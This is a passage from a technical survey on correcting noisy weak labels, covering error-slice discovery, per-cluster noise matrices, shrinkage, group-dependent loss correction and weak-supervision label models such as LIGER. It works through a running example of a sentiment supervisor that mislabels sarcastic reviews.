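| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

*Precision-at-10, in percent, by type of slice.*

The new method also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence because it is the only method that optimizes for compactness. The precision scores are more convincing because they depend on slices defined independently. Yu and colleagues also tested the method on text, using a classifier that detects toxic online comments. The classifier was right on 61.2% of toxic comments overall but on only 25.2% of those in the discovered slice, compared with 56.1% in Domino's slice. Most comments in the new slice spoke positively about minority groups, and the classifier seems to have treated this as a sign that they were harmless.

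*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for slices using concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts from an input, such as "blond hair", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method changes one concept at a time to see which ones most affect the class prediction on misclassified examples. It then clusters only those examples, by the model's scores for the influential concepts, and explains each slice by the concepts that most affect membership in it. In a task of adding handwritten digits, one slice contained cases where the model read a 3 on the right as a 2.

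On four image datasets, with the model's two stages trained jointly, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 of 0.83 to 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino. The difference was larger for whole slices, where the share of members that belonged to the matching known slice was 0.66 to 0.95 for CB-SLICE and 0.02 to 0.53 for Domino. Konforti and colleagues think the advantage comes from clustering only the errors. The annotated concepts probably also helped, because they included properties that defined the known slices, such as the background behind a bird. If the shop's list of concepts left out sarcasm, CB-SLICE would have no direct way to group the sarcastic reviews.

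A language model could generate entries for the list. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding the failures of object detectors, a language model generates hypotheses such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model then scores how well each example fits the hypothesis, from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues keep a hypothesis only if the error rate rises with the score, which guards against groups that the scoring model has hallucinated. On their benchmark, precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. They had replaced all errors outside the known slices with correct answers, so the benchmark had less noise than a real audit would. A text version for the shop would be simple to build, and one of its many hypotheses could be "the reviewer is being sarcastic".

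### Assigning pool examples to slices

Domino's slicing functions need the true label, which the pool lacks. The solution is to leave the true-label factor out of the fitted mixture, so that membership depends on the input and the weak label alone. The probability that a pool example belongs to group $j$ becomes

$$P(j\mid z,\hat y)=\frac{\pi_j\,N(z;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,q_j(\hat y)^{\gamma}}{\sum_k \pi_k\,N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)\,q_k(\hat y)^{\gamma}},$$

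and the probability that its true class is $y$ is $\sum_j P(j\mid z,\hat y)\,p_j(y)$. When $\gamma=1$ this follows exactly from the model's assumptions, because the frequencies of the true labels in each group sum to one. At $\gamma=10$ it is only an approximation, and a team should check the resulting probabilities against gold labels.

Suppose the pool contains a sarcastic review with a negative weak label. It could be one of the positive sarcastic reviews that the supervisor marked negative, which make up 7% of all reviews, or one of the negative ones it marked correctly, which make up 3%. If the embedding captures sarcasm but not the underlying opinion, the review fits both groups equally well, and the formula correctly gives a 70% chance that it is positive. The error slice found in the gold set contains only wrong weak labels because Domino used the true labels to build it, so its 100%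 error rate doesn't carry over to the pool.

An error rate for the pool therefore has to come from gold examples that the team has sorted in the same way as the pool:

1. Find the slices with one part of the gold set.
2. Write or train a membership rule that uses only the input and the weak label.
3. Apply the rule to the rest of the gold set, and measure the supervisor's error rate in each predicted slice.
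4. Apply the same rule to the pool, and use those error rates there.

Splitting the gold labels makes the error estimate imprecise when they are scarce. If the shop divides its 200 gold-labeled reviews in half, about 20 sarcastic reviews remain for measuring the error rate, so the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The membership rule depends on the method:

| Method | How to place a pool example |
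|---|---|
| Domino | Drop the true-label factor from the mixture |
| Spotlight | Check whether the embedding falls inside the region |
| InfEmbed | Train a classifier to predict the cluster from an ordinary embedding and the weak label |
| Manifold compactness | Count how many of its nearest gold neighbors belong to the slice |
| CB-SLICE | Compare its concept scores with those of the slice and of correctly labeled examples |
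| GH-ESD | Score it against the hypothesis |

Using the weak label in place of the missing true label in InfEmbed would make every example look correctly labeled, because the weak label is usually the supervisor's own top answer and $y-p$ would therefore be small. CB-SLICE's membership probabilities need no true label, but its clusters contain only errors. The probabilities add up to one across the error slices even for a review that the supervisor labeled correctly, so they show what kind of error a review resembles but not how likely an error is. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for auditing object detectors, addresses this by finding dense clusters of errors and then adding the correct detections near each cluster, which makes it possible to calculate an error rate.

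Any membership rule will make mistakes of its own. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, faced this problem when they used CLIP to tag images with attributes. Let $a$ be the share of predicted members that truly belong to the slice, and $b$ the share of predicted non-members that truly do not. If the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the tagging mistakes, the true error rate in the slice is

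$$\frac{b\,e_{\text{in}}-(1-a)\,e_{\text{out}}}{a+b-1},$$

where $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ are the error rates observed among predicted members and non-members.

Suppose the shop's rule marks 2,000 reviews as sarcastic, and 80% of them are. If the supervisor mislabels 70% of sarcastic reviews and 5% of the others, its observed error rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5% = 57% in the predicted slice. Elsewhere, where 5% of the reviews are sarcastic, it is 8.25%. The formula gives (0.95 × 57% − 0.2 × 8.25%) / 0.75 = 70%, the true error rate for sarcastic reviews. The shop should use this figure to judge how badly the supervisor handles sarcasm. For correcting labels, it should use 57%, the error rate among the reviews it will correct. If fewer than 69% of the predicted members were sarcastic, most of their weak labels would be right, and reversing them all would add more errors than it fixed.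 Gannamaneni and colleagues also found that the tagger's mistakes and the supervisor's are sometimes related. A tagger may well miss the subtlest sarcasm, which the supervisor probably misreads most often.

### Clustering disagreements

A second model can reveal problems before anyone has gold labels. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so a team can embed those inputs and look for clusters. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses a related approach to compare language models. It finds groups of words in context on which one model outperforms another, then has a third model check whether each group is coherent and either name it or reject it.

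A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. Suppose the shop adds a second sentiment model with the same error rates as the first, 70% on sarcastic reviews and 5% on the rest, and the two models err independently within each group. They will disagree on 42% of sarcastic reviews and 9.5% of the others, so sarcasm stands out. But two models that were each wrong on 30% of sarcastic reviews would also disagree on 42% of them. Someone has to check a few labels in the cluster to find out whether the error rate is closer to 70% or 30%.

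The student is a convenient second model, but where it disagrees with the weak labels, the student can be the one that is wrong. The shop's student gets every ordinary review right and every sarcastic one wrong, so it disagrees with 400 wrong weak labels on ordinary reviews and 600 correct ones on sarcastic reviews. Clustering would find both groups. A team that always trusted the student would correct 400 labels and replace 600 correct labels with wrong ones.

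Errors that both models make never appear as disagreements. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how common these are when two models judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

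The same algebra applies to two sentiment models, the supervisor and a second model. Each is wrong on 18% of reviews, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.46 because both struggle with sarcasm. Both are wrong on 10% of reviews, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. Disagreement between them reveals 380 of the supervisor's 400 errors on ordinary reviews but only 420 of its 1,400 errors on sarcastic ones. If the second model misread exactly the same sarcastic reviews as the supervisor, the two would never disagree on sarcastic reviews, and the worst slice would appear to be the most reliable.

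Choosing a second model from a different developer helps little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the accuracy of the particular models matters more than who developed them.

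Adding more models does not solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were so correlated that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The models were mostly older, but Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier findings that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

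Gorbett and colleagues found a way to catch some shared errors without labels. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, and if both models accept both statements, each model must be wrong at least once. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It would do little for the shop, though, because a model that takes sarcasm literally will call a sarcastic compliment positive and deny that it is negative, so its two answers are wrong but consistent. With labels, Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that two models accept by how likely they are to be false. It had an 82% chance of ranking a shared error above a correct agreement on familiar datasets and about a 65% chance on new ones.

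### Audits of language-model annotators

Language models now supply many of the weak labels that crowdworkers once did, and they also make errors concentrated in particular slices. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model may consistently misclassify certain topics or do worse on particular linguistic styles. Published audits of these annotators tend to use simpler tools than Domino.

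In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) audit the annotating model together with its codebook, the written instructions that define each category. They run the model on a labeled development set, find the classes with the worst scores and use a confusion matrix to see which classes it mixes up. Then they read five to ten documents from each major pattern of error and decide whether the fault lies with the model, the instructions or the reference label, or whether the case requires a new rule. They rewrite the instructions only if most of the documents they read show the same repairable defect. The revisions reduced the targeted errors on held-out documents in tests on reports of political violence and on politicians' statements about European summits.

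Tai and Li used 573 labeled documents for the first test and 172 for the second, which a team with a modest gold set could match. Because they correct the instructions, the supervisor can relabel the whole pool without anyone estimating which labels are wrong. But a confusion matrix shows only which classes the errors fall in. In the shop's data, positive and negative reviews have the same error rate, so the matrix would be symmetrical and would not reveal the problem with sarcasm. An auditor would notice it only by reading the misclassified reviews, most of which are sarcastic.

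*FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models, embeds each of 1,253 difficult tasks according to which of 18 models fail it, and reports that this organizes failures better than the text of the task does. The embedding requires correct answers, so it could group the shop's gold reviews but not the pool. For the pool, a team could instead record which label each model gives, although this would again miss errors that all the models share.

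When models all make the same errors, the inputs may be ambiguous. *LR-Robot* (2026), a system for sorting research papers into categories, compared five language models with human labels on 417 papers and found that the models largely got the same papers wrong. It attributes this to abstracts that leave out details of the method or fit several categories. A slice discovery method would correctly report such papers as an error slice, but if the text doesn't settle the category, the gold label is partly a judgment call. Before correcting thousands of pool labels to match the gold ones, someone should read the slice and check that its gold labels are right.

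## The case for a separate noise matrix in each cluster

Human labelers make different mistakes on different kinds of images, even within one class. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, with three workers per photograph. The correct labels were already known, so every error could be identified. The researchers split each true class into five clusters of similar images and counted how often the images in each cluster received each label. If the noise were class-dependent, meaning that error rates depended only on the true class, the five clusters of deer, for example, would have the same label frequencies apart from chance, but in the human labels they clearly differed.

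To rule out chance, Wei and colleagues drew synthetic labels from the global noise matrix of the human labels, so that the synthetic errors depended only on the class. In each cluster, they measured the distance between the human and synthetic label frequencies. They compared this distance with the distance between two sets of synthetic frequencies, which differ only because of randomness in the clustering. The first distance was much larger (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). When they tested each class separately, the difference was significant for all except automobiles. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, it was significant for about 50 of the 100 classes.

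The tiny p-value exaggerates the evidence because the test repeated the measurement ten times on the same images. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the differences. Wei and colleagues conclude that the noise in the other 50 or so classes of CIFAR-100 can be treated as class-dependent. But those classes have only 500 images each, or about 100 per cluster, so the test could easily have missed real differences.

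They also measured how these patterns affect a student's accuracy. For the hardest version of the labels, they picked a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. With forward correction, a student reached 79.8% accuracy when trained on these labels and 86.9% when trained on synthetic labels with the same global matrix. Without correction, the figures were 77.7% and 86.7%. The pattern of human errors therefore lowered accuracy by 9 points without correction and 7 points with it, so a single matrix recovered only about 2 points. More matrices might recover some of the rest, but the experiment did not include them. On CIFAR-100, the corrected student did equally well with human and synthetic errors.

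### One matrix per cluster, step by step

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Extended T*, developed a way to estimate a matrix for each cluster. Their matrices also have an extra row for images that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a stranger in a collection of celebrity faces. The procedure is:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels and use its internal features as embeddings.
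2. Find anchor points, which are examples that almost certainly belong to a particular class.
3. Divide all the examples into a small number of clusters by their embeddings.
4. In each cluster, read the network's predicted label probabilities at the anchor points of class $i$, and use them as row $i$ of that cluster's matrix.
5. Train the student with importance weights, which multiply the loss on each example. Make small revisions to the matrices as training continues.

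If the student gives class $i$ probability $g_i(x)$, the weak label is $j$ and the example is in cluster $c$, the weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{g_j(x)}{\sum_i T^{(c)}_{ij}\,g_i(x)}.$$

The numerator is the student's probability that the weak label is the true class. The denominator is the probability that an input like this one would receive that weak label. Suppose the student is 90% sure that a sarcastic review is positive. Under $T_{\text{sarcastic}}$, a positive weak label has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so it gets a weight of 0.9/0.34, or about 2.6. A negative weak label gets a weight of 0.1/0.66, or about 0.15. Under the global matrix, the weights would be 1.2 and 0.41, so the student would learn much more from the wrong labels than it does under $T_{\text{sarcastic}}$.

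Anchor points would fail on the sarcastic reviews. Without gold labels, the obvious anchors for "positive" are the reviews that most often get a positive label. Among sarcastic reviews, those are the complaints, which the supervisor labels positive 70% of the time. The method would therefore estimate an error rate of 30% instead of 70%, and the corrected student would become fully confident in the wrong answers.

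A gold set removes this problem. In step 4, a team takes the gold examples of class $i$ that fall in cluster $c$ and counts their weak labels:

$$\hat T^{(c)}_{ij}=\frac{\text{gold examples in } c \text{ with true class } i \text{ and weak label } j}{\text{gold examples in } c \text{ with true class } i}.$$

The other steps can stay the same. The team no longer needs to assume that the supervisor is right more often than wrong, because it can check this against the gold labels.

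Each cluster needs to mix examples from different classes. Wei and colleagues could cluster within each true class because they had every correct label, but a team has to assign pool examples to clusters using only the input and perhaps the weak label. If the embedding mostly separates positive reviews from negative ones, the clusters will nearly match the classes. Each cluster's matrix will then have only one row with much data, and together the matrices will add little information to the global matrix. Xia and colleagues therefore require every cluster to contain anchor points for every class.

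### Tests of one matrix against several

Xia and colleagues tested one, two and three matrices on artificial noise and on two collections of faces from the web:

| Training data | No correction | Ordinary forward correction | One extended matrix | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with 80% noise | 75.1 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| MS1MV0 faces | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
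| VggFace-2 faces | 91.0 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.5 |

*Accuracy, in percent. The figures for faces are averages over four benchmarks.*

In the CIFAR-10 test, a quarter of the noise came from replacing training images with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Going from one matrix to three added 0.7 points, but the standard deviations across runs were 0.5 to 0.9 points, and the gain almost disappeared when house numbers made up three quarters of the noise. Xia and colleagues generated class-dependent noise, so every cluster had the same true matrix and there was little to gain from estimating extra ones.

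The face collections are a fairer test because their errors arose naturally. On MS1MV0, which has about 10 million images of 100,000 people, three matrices beat one by 1.3 points, more than the 0.8 points that a single extended matrix added to an uncorrected student. On VggFace-2 the gain was only 0.2 points, which Xia and colleagues attribute to its lower error rate. They don't report how much the face results varied between runs, and nobody has checked whether the clusters match real differences in the errors. But the larger gain came from the noisier dataset, as we would expect if the extra matrices were correcting for such differences.

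Zhu and colleagues compared global and local matrices under noise they designed to depend on the image. They estimated the matrices from the labels of neighboring images and used them for forward correction.

| Dataset | Matrices | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One global | 89.7 | 84.6 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 local | 90.0 | 85.5 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | One global | 68.8 | 62.3 | 53.0 |
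| CIFAR-100 | Five local | 67.5 | 61.2 | 49.8 |

*Student's test accuracy, in percent.*

With 60% noise, local matrices added almost 7 points on CIFAR-10, by far the largest gain in either set of experiments. Some of that gain may come from extra training, because the local stage started from the model the global stage had produced. On CIFAR-100, the local matrices did worse at every noise level. Zhu and colleagues explain that a matrix for 100 classes has 10,000 entries, and they estimated each local matrix from about 10,000 examples, which is only about one example per entry.

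### Correction when the groups are already known

Sometimes a team doesn't need to discover the slices. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study labels whose error rates depend on the true class and on a recorded attribute such as sex or race. A disease, for instance, may be diagnosed less reliably in women than in men. For a group $z$, let $\epsilon_z^+$ be the chance that a truly positive example gets a negative label, and $\epsilon_z^-$ the chance of the reverse. When the weak label is positive, they replace the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

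$$\tilde\ell=\frac{(1-\epsilon_z^-)\,\ell(\text{positive})-\epsilon_z^+\,\ell(\text{negative})}{1-\epsilon_z^+-\epsilon_z^-},$$

and they use the mirror image of this formula when the weak label is negative. On average over the noise, the new loss equals the loss on the correct label.

Wang, Liu and Levy assume that the two error rates in a group add up to less than 1. In the sarcastic slice they add up to 1.4, but the correction formula still works. A positive weak label there gives a loss of 1.75 ℓ(negative) − 0.75 ℓ(positive), which correctly pushes the student toward "negative". The formula fails only when the rates add up to exactly 1, because the weak label then carries no information. The assumption matters when someone estimates the rates from noisy labels alone, as Wang, Liu and Levy do in some of their experiments. In practice, the negative term can let a flexible student drive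 the loss down without limit by making extremely confident predictions, a problem that forward correction avoids.

The second method needs only one number per group, $\Delta_z = 1-\epsilon_z^+-\epsilon_z^-$. It takes each example's loss, subtracts the loss on a randomly chosen input paired with another randomly chosen weak label from the same group, and divides the result by $\Delta_z$. When the two classes are equally common, this also matches the loss on correct labels, up to a constant. For the shop, the divisor would be 0.9 for ordinary reviews and −0.4 for sarcastic ones, where the negative sign reverses the direction of training.

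In experiments with artificial noise, these corrections depended heavily on how well the error rates were estimated. On a dataset of arrests with four groups, a model trained on the corrupted labels had an accuracy of 53.7%. The group-specific loss raised it to 65.7% with the true error rates, close to the 66.0% of a model trained on clean labels, but to only 58.8% with estimated rates. On a dataset of incomes, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.2% with the true rates and stayed at 76.0% with estimated ones. These figures suggest that most of the gain in accuracy can depend on knowing the rates, which gold labels are meant to provide, though Wang, Liu and Levy judge the results with true and estimated rates to be similarly good. They did not test a single set of rates for all groups, so it is unclear how much the division into groups contributed.

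### Correcting the sarcastic reviews

Suppose the shop has found all 2,000 sarcastic reviews and knows that 1,400 of their weak labels are wrong. The simplest correction is to flip every label in the slice. This fixes 1,400 labels and makes 600 correct ones wrong, so the number of wrong labels in the pool falls from 1,800 to 1,000, and label accuracy rises from 82% to 90%.

The student can be more accurate than the flipped labels. Most sarcastic reviews of each class now have the right label, so a student that can recognize them and has unlimited data learns the right answer with 70% confidence. With forward correction using the slice's own matrix, it learns the right answer with full confidence, by the earlier formula. Either way, the student gets every review right, compared with 80% under the global matrix.

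This assumes that the student cannot predict which sarcastic reviews the supervisor mislabels. But the supervisor might label sarcastic reviews correctly whenever they contain a laughing emoji and get the rest wrong. Flipping would then make the labels of the emoji reviews wrong, and the student would learn those errors because the emoji identifies them. If the student could learn every error, its accuracy would be 90% with per-slice correction and 82% without it. The gain from correcting the slice is therefore between 8 and 20 points in this example.

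Mistakes in finding the slice reduce the gain. With the membership rule from the earlier example, 80% of the 2,000 reviews marked as sarcastic are sarcastic, and 57% of the 2,000 weak labels are wrong. Flipping all 2,000 labels corrects 1,140 and makes 860 wrong, so label accuracy rises only from 82% to 84.8%.

### How many gold labels each matrix needs

The shop has to estimate the 70% error rate from its gold set. With 200 gold labels, about 40 of them in the sarcastic slice, the standard error is 0.07, which is small enough to decide whether to flip the slice's weak labels. If the true rate is 70%, the chance that at least half of the 40 weak labels are correct is below 1%.

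With 50 gold labels, only about 10 fall in the slice, and the standard error is 0.14. There is about a 15% chance that at least half of the 10 weak labels will be correct, and the shop would then see no reason to flip. Both estimates get worse if the shop also uses some of its gold labels to find the slice.

A full matrix needs more data, because each true class has its own row. In the sarcastic slice, 40 gold labels give 20 for each row, and the standard error of each rate is about 0.10. The problem is much worse with more classes. Ten classes and five clusters make 50 rows, so 200 gold labels leave only 4 per row to estimate ten entries. If the supervisor mislabels one class as another 10% of the time, the 4 labels will include no example of that error about two times in three, and the estimated entry will be zero. Forward correction then gives the error zero probability, so the loss becomes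 infinite if the supervisor has made that error and the student is certain of the true class.

The shop is therefore close to the best case for per-slice correction, because it has only two classes and one large, badly mislabeled slice. A team with more classes can save gold labels by using fewer clusters, or by estimating one error rate per cluster and taking the pattern of confusions from the global matrix.

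### Shrinkage toward the global matrix

A team doesn't have to choose between a noisy matrix for each cluster and a precise global one that fits none of them. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\tilde T^{(c)}=\frac{n_c\,\hat T^{(c)}+m\,\hat T_{\text{all}}}{n_c+m}.$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of gold labels behind the cluster's estimate, and $m$ sets how strong the shrinkage is. Shrinkage has the same effect as adding $m$ imaginary gold labels with the global error rates to the cluster. The more gold labels a cluster has, the less its estimate moves toward the global matrix. With several classes, the formula applies to each row separately, and $n_c$ is the number of gold labels in that row. Shrinkage also removes the zeros, except where the global matrix has them too.

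The right $m$ depends on how much the clusters truly differ. For an error rate, a good choice is the variance of a single gold check (wrong or right) within a cluster, divided by the variance of the true error rates between clusters. If the shop had one cluster with an error rate of 70% and four with 5%, $m$ would be 0.08/0.068, or about 1.2, and an observed rate of 70% from 10 gold labels would shrink only to 64%. If the clusters' true rates instead averaged 18% with a standard deviation of 3 points, $m$ would be about 160, and a cluster with 40 gold labels would take only a fifth of its estimate from its own data.

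The team has to estimate the variance between clusters from the same few gold labels, after subtracting the variation expected from chance, and with five clusters that estimate is rough. Too much shrinkage can also hide the slice the team is looking for. With $m$ = 10 and 10 gold labels, the sarcastic slice's estimated error rate would fall from 70% to 44%, and the correction would treat its labels as mostly right. If one cluster has a much higher estimated error rate than the others, the team would do better to label more of it than to rely on the formula.

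### Dropping or reweighting a slice

A team that doesn't trust its estimate could drop the slice instead. The shop would keep 8,000 reviews with 95% of their labels correct. The student's understanding of sarcasm would then depend on what it learned in pretraining, and on whether training on ordinary reviews teaches it to read everything literally. Dropping makes most sense when a slice's error rate is near 50%, because with two equally common classes such labels carry no information. A binary label that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is wrong 30% of the time, provided the team knows which rate applies.

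If the student can recognize sarcasm, downweighting the whole slice of sarcastic reviews won't stop it from learning the wrong answer with enough training, because the balance between right and wrong weak labels stays the same. A lower weight does help when there are also gold labels that can outweigh the weak ones. But the shop has so few sarcastic gold labels that, with the ordinary loss, they outweigh the weak labels only if each weak label has a weight below 0.05, which is close to dropping the slice.

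Robustness researchers often do the opposite and give more weight to clusters with high loss. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method for classes that contain rare, unlabeled subclasses. It trains an ordinary model, clusters each class by the model's features, and then uses group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) to train a second model that minimizes the highest average loss of any cluster. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. On a task of recognizing blond hair in celebrity faces, accuracy on the worst subclass, blond men, rose from 40.3% to 53.7%.

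GEORGE assumes that the class labels are correct and that the model does poorly on rare subclasses because it has too few examples of them. Its clustering step could still help the shop, since the sarcastic complaints marked positive might form a separate cluster among the examples with that label. But training with group DRO would probably do harm, because the labels in the sarcastic slice contradict one another. The slice's loss stays high however the student is trained, so group DRO would concentrate on fitting those labels.

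*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrates this in a small simulation with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. When 20% of the labels in one of the large groups were flipped at random, group DRO trained only on that group. Methods that upweight individual examples with high loss have the same weakness, according to *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), because mislabeled examples also have high loss. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the labels were flipped at random. It also found that correcting labels by their neighbors can become unreliable when the noise is confined to minority groups, as in the shop's case.

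Reweighting can work if trusted labels determine the weights. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small, carefully labeled set with known groups to weight each of the other training examples. Accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other labels were wrong. Because each example has its own weight, the method can keep the correct labels in a bad slice and discount the wrong ones, which a single weight for the whole slice cannot do.

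## Several weak supervisors whose accuracy varies with the input

Many teams have several cheap sources of labels. In programmatic weak supervision, a team writes labeling functions, which are rules or small programs that vote on an example's label or abstain. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two rules for finding spam comments. One votes "spam" when a comment contains "check out", and the other votes "not spam" when it contains "love". A pretrained model or a crowdworker can also serve as a labeling function. Because the votes often conflict, a label model estimates how accurate each function is and combines the votes into one weak label per example. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), which has a language model write the functions, points out that this is hard because the label model has to learn the accuracies without any true labels.

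Most label models give each labeling function a single accuracy for the whole pool, the same simplification as a global noise matrix. For example, *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates labeling functions automatically but combines their votes with Snorkel, a popular package whose default label model uses only the votes, not the input.

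### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Functions that are usually right will usually agree with each other, so agreement carries information about accuracy. The triplet method, which Daniel Fu and colleagues published in 2020, turns this into a formula for tasks with two classes. Let the true label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the vote $\lambda_i$ of function $i$ be +1, −1, or 0 if it abstains. When the function votes, $\lambda_i y$ is +1 if the vote is right and −1 if it is wrong. Its average is

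$$a_i = E[\lambda_i y] = 2\times\text{accuracy}-1.$$

A function that is right 95% of the time has $a_i = 0.9$, one that guesses at random has $a_i = 0$, and one that is right 30% of the time has $a_i = -0.4$.

Suppose that each function errs equally often in both classes and that the functions make their mistakes independently. Since $y^2 = 1$,

$$E[\lambda_i\lambda_j] = E[\lambda_i y\cdot\lambda_j y] = a_i a_j.$$

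Nobody needs true labels to measure the left side, because it is the rate at which two functions agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Three functions give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution is

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}.$$

This gives the size of $a_1$ but not its sign, because reversing the sign of all three accuracies leaves every product unchanged. Users have to determine the sign by assuming that the functions do better than chance, as they do with agreement between neighboring examples.

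Suppose the shop adds two more sentiment models with the same error rates as the first, and the three err independently within each group.

| Reviews | Agreement between two models | Accuracy by the triplet formula | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Sarcastic | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| All | 84% | 91% | 82% |

The estimate for the whole pool is too high because the models' errors are not independent, and the formula treats their shared mistakes on sarcasm as evidence of accuracy. One remedy is to include the dependence in the label model, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does. Another is to split the pool into parts where the errors are closer to independent. In the shop's case, splitting would correct the estimate for ordinary reviews but not for sarcastic ones.

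### LIGER

Chen and colleagues took the second route with a method called LIGER. It estimates each function's accuracy separately in different regions of an embedding space, and it also reduces the number of abstentions:

1. Embed every example with a pretrained model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3 for text and CLIP for video frames.
2. If function $i$ abstains on an example, find the nearest example on which it voted. If that example lies within a radius $r_i$, copy the vote.
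3. Split the pool into $s$ parts with k-means clustering.
4. In each part $C$, estimate every function's $a_i(C)$ with the triplet formula, averaging over all pairs of other functions.
5. Combine the votes by Bayes' rule, where the product covers the functions that voted:

$$P(y\mid\text{votes},C)\;\propto\;P(y\mid C)\prod_i \frac{1+\lambda_i\,y\,a_i(C)}{2}.$$

Chen and colleagues present LIGER as a method for users without labeled data, but their experiments used between 50 and 9,479 hand-labeled examples per task to choose the radii and the number of parts and to estimate the class balance $P(y\mid C)$ in each part.

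They also proved a bound on the label model's expected loss when no votes are copied. Apart from terms that vanish faster than $1/n$, the loss has three components. One is the uncertainty about the true label that would remain even if the accuracies were known exactly. The other two depend on how finely LIGER divides the pool:

$$\text{bias}\le 2\,d\,(K_y+mK_\lambda+mK_{\lambda,0}),\qquad \text{variance}\le \frac{ms}{n}\,\kappa.$$

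Here $d$ is the average diameter of a part, meaning the distance between the two examples in it that are farthest apart. The three $K$ terms measure how quickly the class balance, the functions' accuracies and their abstention rates change with distance. The number of functions is $m$, the number of examples is $n$, and $\kappa$ is a factor that grows when functions abstain often or agree little. Using more parts makes each part smaller, which reduces the bias but leaves fewer examples for each estimate. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 artificial examples drawn equally from two distributions. Using a single part mixed two different sets of accuracies, while using four or eight meant estimating the same two sets from less data than necessary.

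The main advantage of estimating accuracy from agreement is that the $n$ in this bound is the size of the pool. A noise matrix for the sarcastic reviews relies on about 40 gold labels, but the triplet formula can use all 2,000 sarcastic reviews in the pool. With three models, the formula's standard error would be about 2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 7 points from the gold labels. That precision is useful only if the models' errors are independent within the slice.

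Copying votes involves a similar tradeoff. Suppose function $i$ gains votes on a share $p$ of the examples, where the other functions give the correct label an average probability of $q$. If the copied votes have an average $\lambda_i y$ of $\bar a$, the remaining uncertainty falls by at least

$$2p\,(1-q)^2\,\bar a^{\,2}.$$

A larger radius raises $p$, but it may lower $\bar a$ by copying votes to examples with a different true label. For example, a rule's correct positive vote on sincere praise could be copied to a sarcastic complaint with nearly the same wording.

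Chen and colleagues measured the contribution of each component on six tasks:

| Task | Neither | Parts only | Copied votes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments | 83.6 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Weather tweets | 78.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Married couples in news | 47.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| Basketball videos | 27.9 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| TV commercials | 88.4 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
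| Tennis rallies | 82.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
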